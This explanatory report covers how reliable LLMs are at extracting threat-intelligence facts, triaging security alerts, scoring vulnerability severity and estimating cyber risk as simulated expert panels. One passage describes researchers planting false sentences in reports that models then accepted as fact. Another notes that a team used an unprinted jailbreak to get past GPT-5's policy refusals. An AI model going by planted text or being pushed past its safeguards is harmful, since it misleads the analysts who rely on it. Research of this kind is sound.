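These rates probably make the evidence look worse than it was. Mismatches arose mainly because models gave the standard name of a technique while the report described it in ordinary words. For example, a model listed "Spearphishing Link" and cited a sentence about a malicious hyperlink in an email attachment. An analyst might accept that citation, but it failed the matching rule. In a trial on 30 reports, Qian raised the rate from 5% to 22% just by correcting how the software split PDF text into sentences. The low rates are therefore weak evidence that the facts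 lack support, but they show that exact matching is a poor way to confirm them.

### Asking the model several times

Stated confidence was a poor guide to whether a fact was right, because over 97% of the ratings were between 80 and 100. A simple alternative is self-consistency, which means asking a model the same question several times and counting how often it gives the same answer. Qian repeated each extraction five times with some randomness, so a vulnerability that appeared in four of the five runs would score 80%.

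Self-consistency can help because a weakly supported answer is more likely to change from run to run. The same idea underlies the safeguard that reduced GPT-5's wrong answers on SimpleQA, which was to abstain when two answers disagreed.

Qian's registered pass mark required the 30% of facts with the highest scores to have a precision at least 10 percentage points above the average. On the test set, self-consistency passed for both models and all three kinds of fact. For DeepSeek's group names, precision was 50% in the top 30% and 32% overall. On the rest of the collection, self-consistency missed the mark for vulnerabilities, with gains of about six points.

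A better ranking can still contain mostly errors. For vulnerabilities in the test set, the share found in the answer key rose by 12 or 13 points from about 6%, so more than four in five of the top-ranked ones were still not in the key. The highest-scored entries were not always the most reliable, either. In a ranking of group names, 11 of the first 13 were wrong.

A model can give the same answer on every run because the text leads it to that answer, even if the answer is false. Qian demonstrated this by adding one false sentence to each of 45 reports. When the sentence claimed the attackers had used a particular vulnerability, DeepSeek accepted the claim in 95.6% of cases and GLM in 100%. The fake vulnerabilities had an average self-consistency score of 89%, and the models were about as confident in them as in the real ones.

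That test is harsh, because the model's task is to extract what a report contains, and a person with only the altered report would probably have believed the sentence too. In a fairer version, the added sentence mentioned a fake vulnerability and stated that it was unrelated to the case. DeepSeek still recorded the vulnerability as part of the attack 26.7% of the time, and GLM 4.5% of the time. Qian did not run these tests on GPT-6.1-Sol, so it is unclear how a stronger model would do.

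Repeated errors also occur outside cyber threat reports. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, gave science and trivia questions to Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 further runs. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A detector based on agreement between answers was good at finding inconsistent errors but no better than chance with self-consistent ones.

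Comparing different models may help more. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which one Qwen model made a self-consistent error.

### Limits of the evidence

Qian used LLMs to separate background mentions from facts missing from the key. The LLMs' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.68. It rose to 0.79 after Qian excluded borderline cases, and the pass mark of 0.7 applied to this second figure. People had yet to check the LLMs' judgements.

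The LLM annotators might also share a weakness with the models they were judging. When DeepSeek checked its own output, it judged 92.5% of the wrong facts that appeared in the text to be relevant to the attack, almost the same as for correct facts (93.3%). If the annotators often made this mistake, background mentions would be even more common than Qian estimated. The share of invented facts depends less on these judgements because it came from a text search, but the search was deliberately lenient, so 1.2% is a minimum.

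Much of the low precision comes from the strict answer key, which lists only the main facts of each campaign, so any other fact a model reports counts as an error. Mezzi and colleagues used a narrower scoring rule on the same collection and found a precision of about 70% for vulnerabilities, so DeepSeek's 6% in the later study does not mean newer models are worse. When Qian limited DeepSeek's output to three items, its precision on vulnerabilities rose from 6% to 38%, although the average F1 score per report hardly changed.

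Scores in this field depend heavily on the rule for what counts as a match. Hakim and Song (2026), in *Ranked by the Matcher*, scored one fixed set of extracted facts under different matching rules, and the F1 score ranged from 0.16 to 0.70. They also inspected 12 extraction systems and benchmarks and could reconstruct the published matching rule for only five. If a bank compares two products by their published scores, the difference may come from the matching rules rather than the products.

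Tests with other answer keys also find that models include too much. An LLM system in *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) extracted an average of 24 techniques from each of 105 labelled reports, with 19% precision and 46% recall. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which used data from a working threat intelligence team, found that older models, including GPT-4o, had high recall but low precision when deciding which articles deserved further analysis.

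Models can also miss much of what they are asked to find. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 the raw logs of 45 malware samples instead of finished reports. The models had to pick out traces of the attack, such as altered files, from thousands of ordinary events. They found 25% to 31% of the 1,472 traces that two analysts had labelled, with a precision of 51% to 78%. They tended to choose items with suspicious-looking names and miss traces with ordinary-looking ones.

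Part of the low recall may come from the method, because Vasan and colleagues counted a trace only if it appeared in at least two of three runs. This form of self-consistency discards some correct answers along with wrong ones.

The models did better at naming the techniques in the same logs, with F1 scores of about 0.72, but they listed some techniques without evidence in the log and missed others that it plainly recorded. The researchers concluded that the models had learned the techniques but had trouble assessing whether a log contained enough evidence of them. This conclusion is close to Qian's diagnosis and is based on human labels and stronger models.

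All of these tests concern cyber security. Qian expects the same types of error in fields such as medicine and law, but has not tested this.

### Other explanations and possible repairs

Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, also argued that hallucination is not the main problem. They tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks ranging from fact extraction to predicting attacks and recommending patches. Then they sorted the failures into three types, which can overlap:

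- **Spurious correlation** is treating things that appear together as if they were connected. It affected 20% of the test cases for general-purpose models.
- **Contradictory knowledge** is confusion caused by sources that conflict or have gone out of date, which affected 36%.
- **Constrained generalisation** is failure on threats unlike those in the training data, which affected 34%.

In one of Meng and colleagues' examples of a misplaced fact, a Microsoft bulletin listed many vulnerabilities, and a threat report cited one of them, PrintNightmare. GPT-5 wrongly concluded that attackers had exploited all the listed vulnerabilities in the same campaign. The researchers call this co-mention bias and found it in fewer than 5% of cases.

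That is consistent with Qian's 65.6%, which is a share of the extracted facts in one task, where background mentions are an obvious source of error. Meng and colleagues measured a share of all cases across many tasks, including some, such as recommending a patch, in which a model can fail in other ways. However, none of their 15 subtypes is plain invention, so their results can't confirm that it is rare.

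If most errors are misplaced facts, narrower questions should help. *TagZilla* (Gomez and Caballero, 2026) used ordinary software to find every web address, file fingerprint and similar indicator in a report. An LLM then decided from the context whether each indicator was malicious and which group or malware it belonged to. On 100 reports with 1,534 hand-labelled indicators, a small open model achieved an F1 score of 0.94 for identifying the group or malware. The task differs from Qian's, so the scores are not comparable, but the result suggests that even a small model can separate relevant material from background when asked to do so.

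Another approach is to check each fact after extraction. *CTI2TTP* (2026) gives the model a proposed technique, its official definition and the passage meant to support it, and keeps the technique only if the model scores the support highly enough. Meng and colleagues similarly recommend requiring a quotation that shows an entity's role in the attack and rejecting any link based only on two names appearing together. Their full set of repairs reduced co-mention bias in general-purpose models from 4.6% of cases to 1.1%. None of these methods would reliably catch a false sentence in the report itself, because that sentence would count as supporting evidence.

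### When invention is still likely

Models are more likely to invent facts when they have no source document. Mezzi and colleagues also gave their models the name and description of an attack group, without a report, and asked which vulnerabilities it had exploited. Precision was 10% to 21%, compared with 67% to 72% when the same models extracted vulnerabilities from reports. Some of the answers counted as wrong may have been real vulnerabilities that the group exploited in attacks outside the collection, rather than inventions.

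Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*. They made up 100 CVE numbers and asked ChatGPT to describe the vulnerabilities. It wrote believable descriptions for 97 of them. When the researchers asked whether the numbers were real, it identified none as fake. For 100 real numbers, 95 of its descriptions were totally different from the official ones. One person made all these judgements, and the model is now old. The prompt for the descriptions also required a completed form and no other text, which left little room to decline.

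Newer models still invent names for software packages. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Of the packages they mentioned, 3.6% to 5.0% did not exist. An attacker can publish malicious software under an invented name and wait for someone to install it. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so even agreement between models from different companies does not prove that an answer is true.

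An LLM also has more room to invent things when it drafts a report than when it extracts a list. Qian's 1.2% figure covers the names of groups, vulnerabilities and techniques, but not the sentences an LLM writes around them, such as the false claim in the fictional bank's incident log that the stolen file was encrypted.

Giving a model a source document helps only if the document is relevant to the question. *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked models about 500 vulnerabilities but supplied information about different ones. The models often treated the information as correct and based their reasoning on it.

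## Misclassification in tests on security alerts

If an AI system wrongly closes a security alert, nobody may ever look at it again, whereas an analyst who gets a wrong fact from a threat report may still catch the error before acting on it.

### Why closing an alert needs more evidence than escalating it

Security software raises an alert when activity matches a detection rule, such as many failed logins from one address. A junior analyst then looks for context and either closes the alert or escalates it to a more experienced colleague. *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) points out that wrongly closing an alert can delay both the discovery of an attack and the response to it. Meanwhile, the intruder keeps access, and the organisation can't meet a reporting deadline for an incident it hasn't noticed. A needless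 escalation only wastes some of an analyst's time.

Suppose that missing an attack costs M, a needless escalation costs W, and the probability that an alert comes from an attack is p. Closing the alert has an expected cost of pM, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. Escalating is cheaper when

p > W / (W + M)

If missing an attack is 999 times as bad as escalating needlessly, the team should escalate any alert with more than a 0.1% chance of being real.

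Security teams can't escalate every alert. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million alerts from a US supercomputing centre, where a nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. At least 27% of the alerts came from attacks that failed, and 49% were "benign triggers", in which the rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), practitioners also attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers. To close such an alert safely, an analyst needs to know what is normal in the organisation.

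### A test in which the model had to find the evidence

Tsegai and colleagues built a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH to test whether LLMs can gather this context themselves. They took four days of logs recorded on a company network under attack and replayed them through Wazuh, a monitoring system that stores logs and raises alerts. They then sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack.

The model received one alert at a time and no other evidence. It could search for related alerts, look up a user or an address, count alerts and look for unusual patterns. It then had to close or escalate the alert. The researchers scored each decision by matching the alert to a list of known attack events, which the model could not access.

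They used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in five ways:

| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, using each result to choose the next | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority decision | 54.2% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own decision and revises it | 51.1% |
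| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, answers its own checking questions and revises its decision | 70.2% |

(The rates for ReAct and Self-Refine follow from other counts in the study.)

Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, did best. Self-Consistency processed more than five times as much text per alert and missed 31 more attack alerts. Repeating the question had helped rank facts from threat reports, but taking a majority vote of repeated answers did not help here.

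Most of the missed alerts could be classified correctly. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five approaches, and only 26 were missed by all five.

### Why the model closed real attack alerts

A search can return no records because nothing happened, or because the model searched the wrong hour, computer or keyword. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but 30.3% when at least one did. It closed nearly all harmless alerts whether or not its searches returned a record.

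In this test, finding no records was no evidence that an alert was harmless. Across the five approaches, the model closed an alert after finding no records in 1,148 investigations, and the alert was harmless in 937 of them, or 82%, the same percentage as in the whole sample. A security team could easily overlook this problem, because almost every alert in a live queue is harmless and nearly all of these closures would be correct.

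Empty searches explain only part of the result, since they preceded 211 of the 602 wrong closures. In the other 391, the model had found at least one record. Alerts with few related records may also be harder to classify for other reasons. But comparing Direct-Prompt with ReAct suggests that the searches themselves mattered. On the 120 attack alerts for which both approaches found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct did worse overall largely because it ended up with no records more often.

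Self-review made the results worse. Self-Refine's review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, while Chain-of-Verification's corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly changed closures into escalations, which raised its false positives from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification caught 121 attack alerts before its review and 67 after. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model had retrieved no new records, so it was only reinterpreting what it already had.

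The model also didn't investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating one, although a wrong closure does more harm. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation. This overlaps with the problem of empty searches, since a model that closes alerts after finding nothing will have made fewer successful searches before closing them.

Human analysts make similar mistakes. Kersten and colleagues observed five junior analysts during 400 investigations and found that they often relied on assumptions without considering all the relevant evidence. Kersten and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation in which checking things in a fixed order raised analysts' odds of classifying an alert correctly by 167%.

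### AIDA, a system with a separate challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis). It uses one model in three roles, each with its own context, plus ordinary software that runs the searches:

1. The Strategist decides what to look for. The software, called the Executor, runs each search and adds the result to a ledger that no component can edit afterwards. The ledger distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run.
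2. After at most five searches, the Strategist must commit to a decision and cite the ledger entries that support it.
3. The Adversary sees the decision and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions and missing evidence.
4. The Judge makes the final decision or asks for specific further evidence, for up to three rounds. It may escalate an alert only on concrete evidence of an attack. It may close one only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the investigation has been thorough enough.

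In one case, the Strategist recommended escalating an alert about seven successful logins to a mail account within three minutes. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert as harmless.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones to analysts. In total, it sent analysts 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other approaches. A perfect system would have sent 18.0%, the share of alerts that were attacks.

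The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time to close a harmless alert. It never rescued an attack alert that the Strategist wanted to close, and it never asked for a second round. The large fall in missed attacks therefore came from the Strategist. Tests on 300 of the alerts, including 54 from the attack, support this:

| Version | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Tokens per alert |
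|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| Full AIDA | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed no more attack alerts than the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). The Judge's clearest benefit was preventing the Adversary from escalating too much. The differences between the other versions were too small to be statistically reliable.

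The reason the Strategist did so much better than the five standard approaches is less clear. The researchers instructed it to treat missing an attack as much worse than escalating needlessly. They also instructed it not to take a lack of related events as evidence that an alert is harmless, especially for scans, where the alert itself may be the only sign of an attack. Nearly all the attack alerts in the test came from scans, and the researchers had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same network. All four versions in the table also used the ledger and the Executor, so the comparison cannot separate their effect from that of the instructions. A security team could easily add similar warnings to its own system's instructions and measure the difference.

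AIDA's results also depended on the model it used. On the same 300 alerts, AIDA did as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, as with GPT-4.1. With Llama 3.1 8B, it missed 49 of the 54 attack alerts. With Gemma4 31B, it missed none, but more than a third of the alerts it escalated were harmless.

### Limits of the ALERT-BENCH results

Two detection rules for rejected web requests produced 220 of the sample's 225 attack alerts and none of its harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed all the others would have outperformed AIDA, missing only 2.2% of attack alerts and producing no false positives. Nobody could have known this in advance, and the filter would do badly on a network where ordinary visitors trigger the same rules. But its success on this sample means that the test provides little evidence of how well AIDA distinguishes attacks from similar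 legitimate activity.

AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts from web scanning but only one of the five from other stages of the attack. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but two of them concerned an attacker gaining administrator rights, which is more serious than a scan. Three of the seven alerts AIDA missed had log entries identical to harmless ones except for the time and process number.

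Another test of AIDA used a second network recording, in which the attacks included password cracking and data theft. Of 337 alerts, about 20 came from attacks. AIDA caught 19 of these and raised two false alarms. It missed the other because the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once and found only the original alert, which all three roles then agreed to close.

A second opinion based on the same searches would not have exposed the theft from the fictional bank either, because the search tool had no access to the server's logs. One alternative is to let people decide whether to close an alert. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach at a university security centre, where the AI system gathered evidence and drafted reports.

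The miss rates also depend on what counts as an attack. In the security centre that Kersten and colleagues studied, analysts close alerts about failed attacks on internet-facing systems. Under that policy, some closures that ALERT-BENCH counts as misses would be correct.

A system that misses some alerts may still catch the attack behind them, because one attack can trigger many alerts. Yang and colleagues reconstructed a 2021 break-in that set off about 1,100 alerts. A system that missed 40% of them would still have sent analysts about 660. Attacks that trigger few alerts are the greater concern, and 4 of the 11 successful attacks on the centre between 2018 and 2022 could not have been detected from its network alerts.

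GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models may do better than these results suggest.

### Tests that supply more of the evidence

SIABench, the benchmark in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, gives the model a recording of the network traffic behind each alert. In a set of 100 alerts, GPT-5 caught 48 of 50 attacks and made no mistakes on the harmless alerts, an accuracy of 98%. In a set of 35, it caught 4 of 5 attacks and again made no mistakes on the harmless alerts, an accuracy of 97%.

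The test included only five attacks, too few to measure how often a model misses one. All four models caught four of the five, which is consistent with a long-run detection rate anywhere from 38% to 96%. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, also misclassified 16 of the 30 harmless alerts. Accuracy is a poor guide here too, because dismissing all 35 alerts as harmless would have been 86% accurate, the same as DeepSeek's model.

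The larger set is more informative but probably easier than real triage. Its harmless and malicious traffic came from separate recordings, so any sign of an attack in the file was enough to identify a real alert. In practice, an analyst has to pick out the attack from the legitimate traffic around it. GPT-5 triggered policy-violation errors, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules, to complete the tests.

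Longer investigations were harder. In 25 further incidents with 229 questions in total, GPT-5 correctly answered an average of 81% of the questions per incident, but it got every question right in only five. Many failures occurred because a question depended on an earlier one that the model had got wrong.

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) also required the model to search for evidence, but in cloud systems. The researchers, who work at Amazon Web Services, re-enacted attacks based on real incident records and produced 794 test cases. Their agent caught 461 of 475 attacks (97.1%) and correctly closed 234 of 319 harmless alerts (73.4%).

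To combine these rates, they used a score that gives more weight to catching attacks. If D is the share of attacks caught and R is the share of harmless alerts closed, the score is

10DR / (9R + D)

The agent scored 0.94, although the formula printed in the paper swaps D and R in the denominator and would give 0.75. Begimher and colleagues justify the weighting partly on the grounds that a missed attack does more harm. They also argue that a wrong escalation usually reflects caution, while a wrong closure suggests that the agent failed to find or understand the evidence.

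They compare the agent with human analysts, who they say catch 85% to 90% of attacks and correctly close 70% to 80% of harmless alerts. The formula gives a score of about 0.86 for the midpoints of these ranges. They credit the ranges only to "SOC operational data" (from security operations centres), without naming a centre, a period or a sample size, and they don't report any analysts working on the 794 cases. A centre would also find it hard to measure its own detection rate, because it doesn't know about every attack it has missed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the agent does better than people.

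The agent's false alarm count is also uncertain. The results for individual attack types imply about 100 false alarms, not the reported 85. That would lower the share of harmless alerts the agent closed to about 69%, slightly below the range given for analysts.

The agent did worst on harmless alerts about malicious files, closing only 48% of them. The cloud logs it used do not record what happens inside a server, so it often had little evidence. When evidence was scarce, the agent tended to escalate alerts, whereas the standard approaches in ALERT-BENCH tended to close them. An organisation can therefore influence how its system handles missing evidence.

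### Precision when attacks are rare

Precision depends on how common attacks are. They made up 18% of the main ALERT-BENCH sample and 60% of the cases in SIR-Bench, far more than in a live alert queue.

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 alerts, of which 10 come from attacks, and AIDA makes errors at the same rates as in its main test. It caught 96.9% of attack alerts and escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless ones, or about 1.2%. The expected results are:

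- attack alerts escalated: 10 × 96.9% ≈ 9.7
- harmless alerts escalated: 9,990 × 12/1,022 ≈ 117
- precision: 9.7 / (9.7 + 117) ≈ 8%

In the test, where attacks were far more common, AIDA's precision was 95%. The 8% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 errors. A 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from 0.7% to 2.0%, which would put precision between about 5% and 13%.

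A precision of 8% could still be very useful, because analysts would review about 127 alerts instead of 10,000. They would make about 12 needless reviews for each attack alert they found, which is worthwhile if missing an attack alert is worse than making 12 needless reviews.

The number of false alarms differs greatly between systems with similar detection rates. The agent in SIR-Bench wrongly escalated 26.6% of harmless alerts. At that rate, the bank would get about 2,660 false alarms and a precision of 0.4%. Real results would probably be better, because Begimher and colleagues designed their harmless cases to look suspicious. GPT-5 had no false alarms among the 80 harmless alerts in SIABench, but a system with a false positive rate as high as 3.7% would have a 5% chance of the same result. A 3.7% rate would give the bank about 370 false alarms.

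Attacks can also be rarer than in this example. The base rate at the supercomputing centre was about 0.01%, and at that rate AIDA's precision would be below 1%. On a day with 134,000 alerts, it would escalate roughly 1,600 harmless ones. Processing all 134,000 would cost about $14,600, at the reported $0.109 per alert with GPT-4.1.

### Errors in severity and type labels

Security teams also classify weaknesses by severity, which helps them decide what to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) combines ratings of eight features, such as how an attacker gains access and what damage they could do, into a score from 0 to 10. The score determines a level such as "Low", "Medium" or "Critical".

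In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested eight LLMs on 240 vulnerability reports that outside researchers had submitted for a reward. The best combination of model and prompt chose the right severity level for 49.6% of the reports. Always answering "Medium" would have been right for 39.2%.

The models' errors were mostly overestimates. Every combination of model and prompt overestimated the score of at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly classified more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

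Feng and colleagues examined the models' reasoning on four reports. The models treated consequences as demonstrated when a report had described them only as possible, and they often assumed the worst when information was missing. Newer models can do this too. One report showed that a website let users change their email address without entering a password. Claude Opus 5.5 inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the report had not claimed, and gave a score of 6.1. When the researchers reorganised the report to separate observed effects from claimed ones, the score fell to 4.2.

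Missing evidence led models here to treat minor weaknesses as serious, whereas in ALERT-BENCH it led the model to treat attacks as harmless. One likely reason is that a vulnerability report already describes a danger, while most alerts have an innocent explanation. These errors would not cancel out in a bank's risk analysis, because one hides attacks and the other moves minor weaknesses up the repair list. In both tasks, the model should be able to answer "unknown".

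The 49.6% comes from older models such as GPT-4o, and newer ones were tested on only four reports. The labels treated as correct are also debatable, since companies negotiate them with researchers whose rewards often rise with severity. For three of those four reports, two public databases gave different scores. Some of the errors are easy to prevent by having ordinary software calculate the score. For example, two models gave 9.8 for a set of ratings that should produce 10.0.

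LLMs are also unreliable at labelling the type of alert. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) asked LLMs why alerts from working security centres needed no action. The options were expected behaviour, a faulty detection rule, faulty data and too little evidence to tell. A single LLM achieved an F1 score of 0.49, or 0.54 with search tools, while the researchers' system of several agents reached 0.69. Some of the researchers work for Fluency Security, a security company.

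A wrong type label can cause harm after the alert is closed. If a system attributes a correct alert to a faulty rule, staff may narrow the rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of changes to detection rules, points out that triage deals with alerts a rule has already produced, while narrowing changes the rule permanently. One wrong label could therefore prevent alerts about later attacks.

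## AI risk estimates and scenarios compared with outcomes and expert panels

Researchers can score alert triage against a list of known attacks, but next year's losses are not yet known. They therefore test AI scenarios and risk estimates against similar quantities with known values or against the judgement of human experts.

### Why a detailed story persuades

For any two events A and B, the probability that both happen is

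P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Under the conjunction rule, A and B together can never be more likely than A alone, because P(B given A) cannot exceed 1. Each detail added to a scenario therefore lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged.

People often judge a specific scenario to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

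Professional forecasters made the same mistake. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The average answer was 0.14%. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations, averaging 0.47%. The invasion made the scenario more believable by giving a reason for the break, even though requiring both events made it less likely.

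Critics have argued that people may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", which could explain the Linda result. This explains the forecasters' answers less well, because they gave numbers. Wording still matters. In a question about heart attacks, 65% of students broke the conjunction rule when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many men out of 100. A risk workshop could likewise ask in how many of 100 similar years an event would happen.

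Suppose an LLM writes a scenario in which an attacker steals a supplier's password, uses it to enter a bank's network, goes unnoticed for a week, copies customer records and publishes them. If each of the five steps has a probability of 0.7 given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a probability of

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

A reader could agree that every step is likely and overlook that the whole scenario, at 17%, probably won't happen. That figure covers only this path. Attackers could also get the records through a dishonest employee or a flaw in the bank's website, so the overall probability of a leak is higher.

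### What makes a scenario unsupported

Readers can't yet compare a scenario about next year with what happened, but they can look for evidence that each step leads to the next, such as how often attackers who stole a supplier's password then got into the customer's network. They can also check whether the writer stated the assumptions, for example that the supplier has remote access.

The third check is sensitivity, or how much the result changes when an assumption changes. The scenario above has a probability of 8% if each step has a probability of 0.6, and 33% if each has a probability of 0.8. An analyst who can't tell which of these values is closer to the truth should report a range from 8% to 33% rather than a single figure of 17%.

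The fictional bank's £40,000 scenario fails all three checks. It includes no comparable leaks, no statement that it depends on the file being encrypted, and no estimate of the loss if it isn't. A well-supported scenario can still turn out wrong, but a reader can see which part to dispute.

### A panel of experts made of LLMs

When organisations need a probability that nobody can measure, they sometimes use the Delphi method, which the research institute RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts give estimates and reasons independently, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. Three rounds typically take three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested a version in which LLMs fill every role:

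1. Five panellists receive the same evidence. Each is an LLM with instructions to act as a particular kind of expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Each gives an estimate and written reasons.
2. Another LLM, the mediator, summarises the estimates and the main arguments without attributing them.
3. The panellists read the summary and revise their estimates, and software combines the results, usually as a mean or median.

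To measure accuracy, the researchers used three benchmarks that record how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. They removed one agent's success rate from the published results and asked the panel to estimate it from the remaining results and descriptions of the agents. The table compares the errors, in percentage points, of two leading models from 2025 with those of a simple average of the other agents' scores.

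| Benchmark | GPT-5.1: correlation | GPT-5.1: mean error | Claude Opus 4.1: correlation | Claude Opus 4.1: mean error | Simple average: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 5.7 | 0.95 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 4.5 | 0.98 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 5.6 | 0.93 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

These estimates are good, and two of the three open models in the test did about as well. The third, Llama 4 Maverick, had a correlation of only 0.74 on Cybench and was the one model that did not reason at length before answering.

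An early version of Cybench was public before GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 finished training, so the models might have memorized the scores. Lorenz and Fritz therefore prompted them to recall the scores with no other information. The errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, about three to four times as large as in the main test, so memorization can't explain most of the accuracy.

Each panellist also gave a range of plausible values, but these ranges were much less reliable than the estimates. The true value fell within them only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. A bank that treated them as 90% intervals would expect the true value to fall outside them 10% of the time, when it would actually do so 20% to 61% of the time. Banks hold capital against unusually bad years, so they need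 a reliable upper end as well as a good central estimate.

### What happened when the evidence was removed

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the test with the names and descriptions of the agents, the benchmark, or both hidden. A reliable estimator should do worse with less information, and with both hidden, the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. The values are negative partly because removing a strong agent lowers the average of the rest, so a guess near that average will be too low for strong agents and too high for weak ones.

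Most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' names. One panellist placed GPT-4o at about 30% because it was weaker than a model that had scored 38% and stronger than one that had scored 22.5%. Descriptions of the benchmark alone made little difference.

On BountyBench, the correlation within each type of task was only 0.71 even with full information. The 0.97 correlation in the main test partly reflects large differences between task types, since most agents were far better at repairing flaws than at finding them.

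The panels therefore did well when they had a table of closely comparable cases, which a bank estimating the chance of a new kind of loss may not have. On CyberGym, they were furthest off when the hidden agent was better than every agent they could see. An error of the same size also matters more for rare events. Five percentage points is a small error if the true value is 50%, but estimating a 1% yearly probability as 6% would multiply the estimate of expected loss by six.

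The accuracy test also used only one round of estimates, so although it is evidence that LLMs can estimate these success rates, it does not show whether the discussion between panellists helps.

### Comparisons with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz did use the discussion rounds when they repeated three studies of human experts. In the first, by Murray and colleagues (2025), experts estimated the probability that an attacker would succeed in developing malware with an LLM's help. The LLM's ability varied across five levels. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by an average of 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8.

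But Murray and colleagues' two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 must have differed from the second panel by at least 11.6 points. Being close to one group of experts is weak evidence of accuracy when another group gave quite different answers.

The second study, by Barrett and colleagues (2025), concerned ten quantities in a model of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The LLM panels' probabilities were close to the human medians, but some of their counts were not. These are the final medians for attackers helped by the most capable LLM:

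| Quantity | Starting value without LLMs | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two medians in a risk model would give 12,000 attempts from the human figures and 157,500 from Opus 4.1's, about 13 times as many. A reader would not learn of this gap from the written reasons. The two LLM panels mentioned limits such as law enforcement and market saturation equally often, but disagreed on how much those limits would hold attackers back. Across the study, 11 common types of reasoning explained only about 2% of the variation in the estimates beyond the effects of panel and task.

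The third study, by Bamber and colleagues (2019), asked experts how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. For 2050 under high warming, the experts' median was 120 mm and both LLM medians were about 65 mm. For 2300, the two LLM medians differed by a factor of 2.6. When Lorenz and Fritz added observations made after 2018, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. They don't claim that this was the right amount, so the result doesn't show whether the new evidence made the estimates more accurate.

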